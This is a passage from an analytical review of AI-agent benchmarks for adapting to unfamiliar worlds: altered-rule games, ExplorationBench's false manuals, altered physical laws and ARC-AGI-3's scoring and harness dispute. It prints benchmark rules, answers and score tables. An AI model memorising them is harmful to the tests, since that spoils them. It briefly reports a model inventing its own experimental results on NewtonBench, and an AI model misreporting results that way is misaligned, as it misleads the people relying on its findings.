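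Unfamiliarity doesn't explain these differences well. The most recent design is probably the closest to what the models saw in training, yet several agents that read the code did worst on it, and Qwen-3 VL 8B did best on the oldest design. Here too, the changed interface may be harder to use, since the recent designs have pop-up advertisements and more complicated controls.

Ishmam and Marino also measure how often an agent completes a goal in at least one design and fails it in at least one other. For Qwen-3 4B the figure was 75.3%, which they attribute to the designs, but chance alone could produce a figure that high. The agent's average success rate was 20.4%. If it had that probability of success on every attempt, six attempts at a goal in a single design would give mixed results about 75% of the time (1 − 0.796⁶). Some goals are harder than others, which would lower that percentage,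 so the designs may well have contributed. Repeated runs in one design would show how often results vary by chance.

Their training experiments come closer to the comparison that MCPEvol-Bench lacks. They trained copies of three models on successful runs from a single design, either the oldest or the most recent period's, then tested each copy on both. The last column shows how much a mismatch lowers success, calculated as the average success rate on the design a copy was trained on minus the average on the other design. Each design appears once on each side of the subtraction, so its difficulty cancels out.

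| Model | Trained on old, tested on old | Trained on old, tested on new | Trained on new, tested on old | Trained on new, tested on new | Cost of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 23.0% | 9.7% | 13.6% | 20.1% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | 14.6% | 9.7% | 14.9% | 18.4% | 4.2 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 18.1% | 7.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% | 6.0 points |

All three models lost points, but only Qwen-3 4B's loss is clearly too large to be chance. With about 103 test goals per design, each loss has a standard error of around 3.5 points if the four scores are independent.

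Training on the old design also made Qwen-3 4B worse at using the new one. It completed 18.8% of tasks in the new design before this training and 9.7% after, while its score on the old design rose by just one percentage point. This is good evidence that what a model has learned about one interface can interfere with its use of another, even when the new page is in full view.

Training on several designs prevented most of the harm. A copy of Qwen-3 4B trained on all five historical designs completed 30% to 32% of tasks in each of them. In the plain layout, which it had never seen, it completed 29.7%, compared with 23.0% without training. The five-design copy had more training examples as well as more variety, so the gain isn't all due to variety.

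It is unclear whether large models would show the same interference. GPT-5, which produced the training examples, was the only large model to attempt the tasks. It succeeded in 757 of 768 attempts across all six designs, but it had the desired answers and a plan that a person had checked.

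## Worlds whose rules contradict what the model knows

An agent can handle a renamed parameter or a redesigned page without revising its beliefs, because the change is visible and most of its general knowledge still applies. Some testers therefore build worlds in which familiar knowledge gives wrong answers. An agent can't solve tasks there by recall alone, so one that succeeds must have learned something from its surroundings. Failures are harder to interpret because any altered task may simply be more difficult than the original.

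### A survival game with altered rules

Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) built *Mars*, an early test of this kind, from Crafter, a game about gathering materials, making tools and staying alive. They changed the terrain (lava may be harmless), the conditions of survival (cows may attack) and the dependencies between tasks (mining stone may yield diamonds, and making a table may require two diamonds).

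Random changes can make a game unwinnable. If collecting wood requires a wooden pickaxe and making the pickaxe requires wood, the player can never start. Tang and colleagues therefore had a program check that every achievement was reachable and that the world held enough materials.

An agent running on GPT-4 earned an average reward of 7.7 in the ordinary game, where reward comes mostly from achievements worth one point each. It earned 7.4 with altered terrain, 6.4 with altered survival conditions, 5.0 with altered task dependencies and 0.7 with all three changes combined. The harness kept only a short stretch of recent steps in context, so the agent had little chance to learn rules over a whole game.

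The researchers also trained DreamerV3, a learning program that starts with no knowledge of the game, for a million steps in each world. Its reward fell from 11.5 to 5.1 when all three kinds of rules changed, so that world is harder even for a learner without prior knowledge. When only survival conditions and task dependencies changed, DreamerV3's reward was somewhat lower than in the ordinary game, but its overall score, which combines its success rates on 22 achievements, rose from 14.2% to 15.9%. The GPT-4 agent's score fell from 8.0% to 1.3% in the same world, probably mostly because its knowledge had stopped helping or had begun to mislead it.

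When the researchers told the GPT-4 agent the rules, its score rose from 1.3% to 9.2% in the altered world and from 8.0% to 11.6% in the ordinary game. So the agent's main problem in the altered world was that it didn't know the new rules, but even with them it scored lower there than in the ordinary game. Another version of the agent, which wrote down rules as it played, recorded only about 28% of the true ones.

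### A false manual and four rounds of probing

In September 2026, *ExplorationBench* gave a stricter test to ten models much newer than GPT-4. Each model gets a manual that is partly false. In one world, AlienCode, the manual describes a small programming language with 31 rules to discover. In the other, AlienLogic, it describes a system for writing formal proofs, with 24 altered rules. Some rules work as the manual describes, so a model can't assume the opposite of everything it reads.

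The model first sees correct worked examples, ten in AlienCode and eight in AlienLogic. It then explores for four rounds, submitting up to 12 programs or proofs in each round and reading the results. After the examples and after each round, the testers copy the conversation and turn off the tools in the copy. The model lists what it believes the rules are and attempts 70 new tasks in the copy, three times each. The testers then discard the copy so the model can't learn from the test. An interpreter or a proof checker marks every answer.

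One of AlienCode's rules silently combines every whole number in a program with 27 using XOR, an operation that compares the binary digits of two numbers and gives 1 wherever they differ. The command EMIT prints a value, so EMIT(100) prints 127 instead of 100. In binary, 100 is 1100100 and 27 is 0011011. They differ in every position, so the result is 1111111, or 127.

A model might reasonably infer from this output alone that the language adds 27, since 100 + 27 is also 127. EMIT(1) would distinguish addition from XOR, because addition gives 28 and XOR gives 26. To print 100, a model can write EMIT(127), because a second XOR with 27 undoes the first. But inside a function the language uses 53 instead of 27, and 69 of the 70 tasks depend on that.

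One run of Kimi K3 failed because of this exception. The task was to write a function that returns the last item of a list. Kimi K3 correctly chose position 0 but wrote it as 27, which is right only outside a function. Inside one, 27 becomes 46, a position far beyond the end of the list, so the program crashed on every test. Kimi K3 had written the rule about functions correctly after the worked examples, but dropped it from its list of rules while exploring. That run ended at 5.7%, and another run of the same model with the same budget ended at 79.0%. The difference between them is the 73.3-point spread mentioned earlier.

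### What exploring added

No AlienCode run scored above 15.7% before exploring. After exploring, Claude Opus 5 had the best run of any model, at 89.0%, and seven of the ten models exceeded 60% in their best runs. In the no-feedback condition, scores stayed between 0.5% and 11.0%. Kimi K3 got worse in that condition, stating 16 rules correctly after the worked examples but only one after four rounds of thinking, during which it rejected the rest. The models clearly gained the knowledge they needed for the tasks by exploring.

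The headline scores are each model's best of three runs, so they overstate its typical performance. Claude Opus 5 averaged 73.5% and once ended at 49.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run was slightly lower than Opus 5's, at 88.1%, but it averaged 79.5% and never ended below 73.8%. Six of the 30 AlienCode runs finished at least 3 points below a score they had reached earlier, so further exploration can lower a score.

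Scores rose mostly in jumps. Two rules about positions in a list matter in 51 of the 70 tasks. One is that the command PLUCK counts from one, although according to the manual it counts from zero. GPT-5.6 Sol found both rules in its first round, and its score rose from 11.0% to 81.9%. A single program could reveal both, because every value it printed differed from what the manual implied.

*ExplorationBench* also tests whether models learn more from probes they choose themselves. In one control, a model repeats the probes from its own best run and sees the same results, but doesn't decide what to try next. In another, every model gets the same preset probes. The median AlienCode score was 67.4% when models chose their own probes, 41.2% when they repeated those from their best run and 5.7% with the preset ones.

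The paper concludes that models explore best when they design their own experiments, but its comparison overstates the benefit. The 67.4% uses each model's best of three runs, while the repeated probes had one run per model. The median of the models' average scores is 43.0%, hardly more than the 41.2% with repeated probes. Choosing probes may still have helped, because the repeated ones came from the best runs and were probably better than average. In AlienLogic, choosing made almost no difference. The low score with preset probes is much clearer evidence that a model needs probes relevant to what it doesn't know.

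### Finding a rule and using it

A model may find a rule and still fail to use it. When a model's final list correctly stated every rule an AlienCode task required, the model solved the task only 73.4% of the time. Models also sometimes solved tasks that depended on a rule they had stated wrongly, so the lists are an imperfect record of what a model has learned.

The recovered share helps separate the two problems in AlienLogic. In the table, the floor is the score after the worked examples, the explored score is each model's best run, and the ceiling is the score when the model is told the rules and does not explore. The shares are calculated here from the published scores.

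| Model | After examples | After exploring | Told the rules | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 43.3% | 79.5% | 96.7% | 68% |
| Grok 4.6 | 42.9% | 81.0% | 100.0% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.0% | 76.7% | 95.7% | 57% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.2% | 74.3% | 98.1% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.4% | 73.8% | 98.1% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.7% | 59.5% | 100.0% | 25% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25.7 of a possible 44.7 points, or about 57%. All the models used the rules almost perfectly when they had them, so their shortfall after exploring came mainly from not knowing the rules. The floors are high because the changes leave part of ordinary logic intact.

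These shares are rough. Grok 4.6's three runs averaged 72.1%, and using that average instead of its best run would lower its share to about 51%. The floor is also measured before the model has had the extra turns to think, so it is not quite a no-feedback score. Those turns changed AlienLogic scores by −14.3 to +13.3 points. If they had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's floor by 13 points, its share would be about 40%.

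The recovered share is not a reliable way to compare models in AlienCode, because many of them scored higher after exploring than when told the rules. Seven of the ten models did so in their best runs, and five did so on average. Hy4 preview scored 0.5% after the examples, 63.3% after exploring and 28.6% when told the rules, so its recovered share is 223%. Claude Opus 5's share is only 105%, although it scored far higher than Hy4 preview after exploring. Hy4 preview's share is larger because it was bad at using rules it had only read.

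Supplying the rules after exploration gives a better ceiling, as the earlier calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. With this ceiling, Hy4 preview and Claude Opus 5 both have a share of about 96%. But the ceiling depends on how well the model explored, since a model that explores poorly also gets less practice. For Seed2.1 Pro, the ceiling was 56.7%, lower than the 62.9% it scored without exploring, so some of what it had picked up apparently hurt its performance.

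The models also ranked quite differently in the two worlds. Gemini 3.8 Flash tied for third in AlienCode but came last in AlienLogic, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.35. A good score in one such world is therefore weak evidence that a model will adapt well in another.

### Games in which hard work doesn't pay

In ExplorationBench, agents write programs and proofs, which models have practised a great deal. The 20 text games in Learn2Play Bench are closer to everyday situations. In one of them, stealing a colleague's lunch earns a promotion. Li and colleagues measure improvement by fitting a straight line through an agent's scores over successive attempts. The slope is the average number of points gained per attempt.

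They also recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game, who played through the same interface without AI tools. The table gives scores on a common scale. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are harnesses.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +5.22 |
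| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +5.88 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +6.30 |
| Average of all people | 43.6 | 31.2 | +2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +1.83 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people scored higher than any agent. This comparison greatly favours people, because it uses the highest score among more than 20 players for each game, whereas an agent's score averages the best attempts from three trials. The average human player scored lower than ten of the eleven models that played in OpenCode.

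The people in the top three for each game seemed to vary their approach more than the agents did. In games that stayed the same, the similarity between their moves in consecutive attempts was 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for agents running on Claude Opus 5. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and agents did so in 52 of 238 (22%). That difference could easily be due to chance.

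Surface details change in half of the games. To measure how much this slows learning, the researchers also ran those games without any changes. Claude Sonnet 5's learning slope was 4.90 without the changes and 2.23 with them. Claude Opus 5's slope fell less, from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen 3.8 Max's rose from 3.16 to 3.57.

A large loss suggests an agent memorised moves more than it learned rules. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu even though the menu changed. Claude Opus 5 worked out which features the king liked and looked for them in each new menu. The harness also affects the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol lost about half its slope in OpenCode but none in Codex.

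Li and colleagues didn't build versions of the games with ordinary rules, such as an office in which hard work does lead to promotion. The scores therefore show how well agents learn odd rules, but not how much the oddness slows them down. ExplorationBench also lacks such a comparison, since no model had to learn an equally large language with new but unsurprising rules.

### Altered laws of nature

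Benchmarks based on scientific laws come closer to filling that gap. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam et al., 2025) contains 108 altered versions of 12 well-known physical laws. For example, gravity may weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. The agent chooses experiments, sees the results and submits a formula. Each altered law appears in three settings, from a direct measurement to a complex system in which other effects obscure it, for a total of 324 tasks.

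GPT-5, the best of the models tested in 2025, found the correct form of the law in 75.9% of tasks. In the direct setting, it solved 90.3% of tasks with the least altered laws and 87.5% with the most altered ones. In the complex system, it solved 72.9% and 40.3%. GPT-5 seems to have struggled more with separating the law from everything around it than with the law's unfamiliar form, since the most altered laws lowered its score by only 2.8 percentage points in the direct setting.

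Failed runs by a weaker model also had several causes. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) classified the failures of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on NewtonBench and a chemistry benchmark. In about a quarter of these failures, the model recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. On NewtonBench, it more often misread or invented its own results.

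To test whether familiarity itself does harm, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, used both famous laws and laws from papers published after the models' reported cutoffs. Every law has an original and an altered version. In one condition, the model sees the results of four preset experiments and has to give the exact formula. The table shows average success rates for nine models, calculated from their individual results. (The paper's own summary gives somewhat higher averages for the original laws.)

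| Laws | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 52.4% | 0% |
| Recently published | 17.0% | 8.6% |

No model found any of the altered famous laws, though all found some of the altered recent ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar knowledge may stop models from accepting the altered laws. But they altered the two collections in different ways, so the changes to the famous laws may have been harder to recover exactly. GPT-5.5's formulas predicted new results about equally well for both collections, which supports this doubt. It scored 0.426 on the altered famous laws and 0.422 on the altered recent ones, where 1 is perfect.

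The models also did much better when the correct formula was among the options. In another version of the task, the model gets one formula with a hidden switch between the original law and the altered one. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 98.3% of original famous laws and 96.7% of altered ones, so it evidently accepted evidence against a famous law readily when it could see the alternative. Weaker models struggled with the altered laws, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash fell from 91.7% to 48.3%. For the strongest models, the main difficulty was thinking of the altered formula.

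### How far artificial worlds can stand in for real ones

All of these worlds are artificial, and most are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One run of EMIT(1) therefore settles whether the language adds or uses XOR. In a laboratory or a company's computer system, a strange result may be a fluke, the test may be expensive, and a wrong move may do permanent damage. An agent that learns quickly in AlienCode may do much worse in those settings.

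*ExplorationBench* acknowledges this limit. It says that determinism allows an exact check of every experiment and answer, and that the results apply to learning unfamiliar rules in artificial worlds, not to real scientific discovery. This is a fair reply for a test of whether models can learn at all, but it doesn't estimate how much of that ability would remain outside such a world. Zheng and colleagues found that even slight noise in the measurements sharply reduced success on NewtonBench.

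Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, address part of the objection by adding realistic noise. For each of 118 problems taken from scientific papers, they made a new variant of a published formula and built a simulator whose numbers and random errors are calibrated to real data. The agent has a limited number of experiments to find the new formula.

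GPT-6 did best of the 14 models, recovering the complete formula in 42% of problems. For the Beer–Lambert law, which relates light absorption to a substance's concentration, all 14 models gave the published form instead of the new one. An agent would produce this result if it ignored its experiments, but also if it examined them carefully and missed a small extra term in the noise.

The models recovered at least the published form in 92% of cases when all 14 could recite it beforehand, and in 61% when none could. They found the complete new formula in 12% to 13% of cases in both groups. Familiarity therefore helped them find the old part of the formula but barely changed how often they found the whole. However, many of these variants keep the published formula and add to it, so the models' old knowledge is more incomplete than wrong. Any harm from sticking to the old formula may have cancelled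 out the advantage of knowing it.

Artificial worlds can also make agents look worse at adapting than they would be in practice. AlienCode contradicts dozens of basic expectations at once, but a software update rarely does this and usually leaves most of an agent's knowledge useful.

Most of these tests are unrealistic in another way, because the agent knows that it has rules to discover. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that hint by putting agents in 14 simulated rooms, each with one altered physical law, and inviting them to explore freely. GPT-6 Astra identified the law and supported it with experiments in 7 of 42 runs. None of the other 11 models ever did both, although Claude Opus 5 named the right law in 7 runs without adequate evidence.

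In one room, a force pushes a red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object temporarily suspends the force. Both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball unexpectedly start moving again. GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned test to investigate and found the law, while Gemini 3.7 Flash carried on with its plan.

When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue for each room, it succeeded in 12 of 42 runs instead of 7. An improvement is plausible, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The agents also explored a room with ordinary physics, where a judge rejected 13 of their 36 reports for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. In one, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey floor tile had less friction because a ball travelled farther on it after a push, but the ball was already moving when it was pushed.

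## Environments with no familiar counterpart

The altered worlds described above still resemble things a model knows, such as programming languages and laws of physics. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, is meant to avoid that resemblance. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests and an annual competition, released it in March 2026, when the best models scored under 1%. By November one had scored 100%. Much of that rise came from better models and some from more generous harnesses. How much came from practice on similar games is still in dispute.

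### 135 games without instructions

The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn it can press a key, click on a cell or undo its last move, though some games don't allow all of these. Nothing changes until the agent acts. It knows from the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but it doesn't know how to win.

The foundation set up its own game studio to design the games by hand. According to its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers relied only on very basic notions, for example that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things pursue goals. They ruled out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games unlike existing video games and unlike one another. To check that two games differed enough, they looked at whether a single program could solve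 both while being no more than half as long as two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too alike.

An agent has read about thousands of video games, so it will still guess that keys move something in such a game and that later levels are harder. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, which an agent may complete by luck. It won't get much further that way, because the designers' limit for random play was one win in 10,000 tries. An agent without feedback would therefore score close to zero, and almost any score above that has to come from watching what happens in the game.

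The 25 public games contain 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that write programs to model unknown environments. Another 55 games are semi-private. The foundation uses them to test commercial models, so the developers' servers receive the games and could in principle leak them. It guards the remaining 55 games more closely and uses them for its competition. The public games are easier, and the designers deliberately gave the hidden ones different mechanics.

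About ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished. When the foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, it means that somebody solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the public games, which add up to 145 finishes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. Alberto's July 2026 commentary, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, puts human scores reliably above 90%, which can't be right for the average tester.

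### Counting moves against people

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it took compared with a person who had never seen the game either:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the agent needed 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. If the agent needed 20, it scores 25%. The squaring is meant to penalize agents that try everything until something works. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the person, so the agent in the first example would be cut off after 50 and score nothing. The lowest possible score for a finished level is therefore 4%.

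Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the game's score and the last contributes 5/15. Very different performances can therefore get the same score. An agent that finishes only the first three levels, at human speed, gets 6/15, or 40%. An agent that finishes all five but takes 1.58 times as many actions as the person on each level also gets 40%.

ARC Prize has changed which human player it compares agents with. At the launch in March, the baseline for each level was the second-best human player. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the median player among those who completed the level. When the number of players is even, it uses the slower of the two in the middle. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 actions, and an agent takes 50. The agent scores (25/50)², or 25%, under the launch rule and (30/50)², or 36%, under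 the April rule. The foundation made the change because a lucky early choice in at least one game could make the second-best player's action count too low to match. It estimated the overall effect on scores at about half a percentage point.

The same revision raised the maximum score on one level from 100% to 115%, although a game's total still can't exceed 100%. (The formula in the foundation's paper would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115%.) An agent can now make up for a slow level with a fast one, so it can earn a perfect total without matching the median player on every level. At launch, a perfect total required matching the second-best player on every level.

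In a forum post, *momom2's shortform*, momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", because the foundation selects games that people can solve and takes its baseline only from the people who solved them. The foundation does select this way, and the low completion rates make the contrast misleading. But the selection affects the comparison with people much more than the comparison between models. momom2 also objected that the cap hides superhuman play. Raw action counts avoid this problem, and the foundation has since published them for one model.

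### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's official scores come from the semi-private games. Since September, the foundation has distinguished two conditions. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the developer designed for the model, including ones that preserve its private reasoning between moves.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
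|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The March figure is from the April paper, which uses the median baseline. The foundation's launch scores used the second-best player as the baseline and were also all below 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, an account of the results that the foundation announced on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness, but it must be the adapter, because the model's standard score is 81.2%.

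Models outside the leading group have barely improved. In November, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, far below Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.4%. Their scores on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's previous test, were close, at 81.7% and 83.9%. The harness may account for part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3. Even so, skill at inferring a pattern from a few worked examples, which ARC-AGI-2 tests, evidently doesn't guarantee skill at finding things out by acting.

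Open-source systems competed separately, on the fully private games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Among 4,923 teams, the Fields Model team came second with about 71.2% and NVIDIA's team third with about 59.3%, based on the margins in the runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Faisal reports that the winning systems can all run offline. Tufa Labs had also won a preview competition in summer 2025, with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its system in that competition was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen. It searched for a winning combination more than it reasoned about the rules.

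GPT-6 Astra also compares well with people on raw action counts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is again the median player who completed the level. Astra used the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort, and these figures do not correspond to the 62.7% score.

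Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but thinking doesn't count as an action, and Astra could think at length before each one. The human testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each game they finished, with nothing extra for saving moves. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid testers about $13 per game attempted.

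The foundation found that leading models either fail to understand a level or, once they do, play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI agents to solve games eventually but waste many more moves than people. SARBLOH, an agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) that writes its own search programs in Python, fits the foundation's finding fairly well. In one run on the public games, it finished 143 of 183 levels, and on the typical finished level it took 0.77 times as many actions as the human baseline. Its total score was only 59.4% because unfinished levels count as zero.

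### What the harness lets a model remember

GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher in its best adapter run than in its best standard run, with no change to the model. OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% seemed far too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's engineers examined Sol's runs, following the example of ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of two earlier models' reasoning traces.

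They found two problems in the official harness. First, it deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a list of past moves with brief notes, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Second, it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 screens fit. A person needs about 50 actions to complete the sixth level of the game vc33. An agent playing at that pace would lose the level's first screens before finishing it.

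OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. These figures can't be compared with the official 7.8%, which comes from the harder semi-private games.

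François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, accepted much of the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but not to general settings that any paying developer can switch on. By September the foundation was running the adapter itself. GPT-6 Astra's results on the semi-private games show how much the harness matters at each level of reasoning effort.

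| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes almost no difference with the adapter but a large difference in the standard harness, probably because the model has to keep reconstructing its understanding of the game there. Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with reasoning turned off than at low effort. With reasoning off, it may have done its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

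TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, scored with the adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, scored with the standard harness. The complaint is fair, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had announced the 99.9% as saturating the benchmark. But the headline overstates the harness's effect, because 55 of the 92 points between those scores remain when both models use the standard harness. The July experiment also suggests that the model matters, since Sol had the same kinds of memory feature and reached only 38.3%, even though the games were easier.

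Which condition is fairer depends on the question. The foundation keeps the standard harness because that harness treats all providers alike, and because the foundation thinks a truly general system should cope with it. Deciding which observations will matter later and writing them down is a skill that agents need on long jobs. For a comparison with people, however, the adapter seems fairer, because the testers had no scratch pad but could remember their thinking from one move to the next. The choice of harness also affects which model leads. Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness and 2 points behind it with the adapter.

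### General skill or practice on the format

The hidden games were meant to ensure that a high score reflects adaptation, since no developer could train on them directly and what a model learns about the mechanics of the public games should help only a little. The foundation also reads the agents' behaviour as a sign of real reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the foundation attributed Claude Opus 5's jump in July to stronger logical reasoning, and that the model translated games into algebra and formulated equations for reflections. GPT-6 Astra went further and kept notes in its own compact shorthand, listing where each object was and which changes to make in which order.

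In a separate harness that let it run code, Astra started a maze game by writing a program to find paths. When it met guards and then moving patrols, it added programs for each. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what it saw on the screen, which an agent that was only replaying a familiar game would have little use for.

Even when the games are hidden, though, a model may have practised on their format. The foundation's own paper describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites a run in which Gemini 3 received grids of numbers from ARC-AGI-2. The prompt didn't name the test or explain which number stood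 for which colour, yet Gemini 3 referred to the colours correctly in its reasoning.

ARC-AGI-3's format has been public since the 2025 preview. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after that and could have collected examples of people exploring similar puzzles, including their mistakes and recoveries. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain on the benchmark, so this is conjecture.

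The open competition provides firmer evidence that preparation helps on hidden games. Entrants built their systems for ARC-AGI-3, and the best system scored about 72% on games it had never seen. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had no such preparation, scored 5.8% in October. The comparison is loose because the games and harnesses differed and some entrants may have used stronger models. Still, the competition shows that a system built for this type of game can score well on hidden ones.

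The foundation's own test gives only limited support to its case against specialised harnesses. Researchers built harnesses around three public games, and the foundation then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of a game called tr87 with a harness from Duke University, and 0% without it. On bp35 it scored 0% with or without the harness. The paper concludes that gains on games the builders had seen don't carry over to unseen ones. But neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games it lists as the builders' targets. If that list is right, the harness carried over very well to one new game and not at all to another. Only 2 of 14 people finished bp35, whereas 6 of 12 finished tr87, so the harness may have failed on bp35 because that game is harder.

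The Duke harness let the model search its own history with code, a technique that isn't specific to coloured grids. Alexis Fox, one of the harness's developers, and co-authors won first place in the foundation's 2026 paper competition for a similar approach. Such an idea may begin as specialised preparation and later become part of every agent. In April, the foundation predicted that the most general harness ideas would eventually move into the models' own services.

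Testing on a different set of games is a better way to tell practice from general skill. Guanghan Ning keeps Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its improvement over Claude Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. It can't have learned them from the game, so it was relying on prior expectations, which happened to be right. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

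Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on the genre, but acknowledges that Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used. The sizes of the two gains are hard to compare, because squaring the efficiency ratio exaggerates progress. A model that cuts its actions from four times the human number to one and a half times rises from 6% to 44% on ARC-AGI-3, although its efficiency less than triples. The drop on a single game could also be chance. The tie between Opus 5 and Fable 5 on Witness is stronger evidence, because on ARC-AGI-3 Opus 5 scored 30% and Anthropic's Fable-class models about 20%. At least some of Opus 5's lead in July seems to have been specific to one kind of game.

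GPT-6 Astra appeared more than a month later, so this result isn't enough to interpret its much higher score. Practice can also improve adaptation. People who play many puzzle games get better at new ones, partly because they learn to test one thing at a time and to notice what changed. A model that learned such habits from imitation games would still have to discover each hidden game's rules, and the leading models now do. It is unclear whether they would investigate as well in a setting that doesn't look like a puzzle. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff, but the game is a sequel to a well-known one, so much of it would have been familiar.

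### Worlds without surprises or lasting damage

The foundation doesn't present beating ARC-AGI-3 as proof of general intelligence. It describes the benchmark as tightly bounded in scope and format, with deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and without the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The foundation plans to release a successor in early 2027 that tests whether systems can come up with new ideas.

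As in AlienCode, the environment is deterministic, so a single probe can settle a question. An agent can finish a level only by reaching the winning state, so it can't finish by solving the wrong problem. By contrast, an agent that tidies the wrong company's records gets no signal that it has solved the wrong problem.

Mistakes also do little harm. Many games let the agent undo a move, and at worst a bad exploratory move loses some progress and lowers the score.

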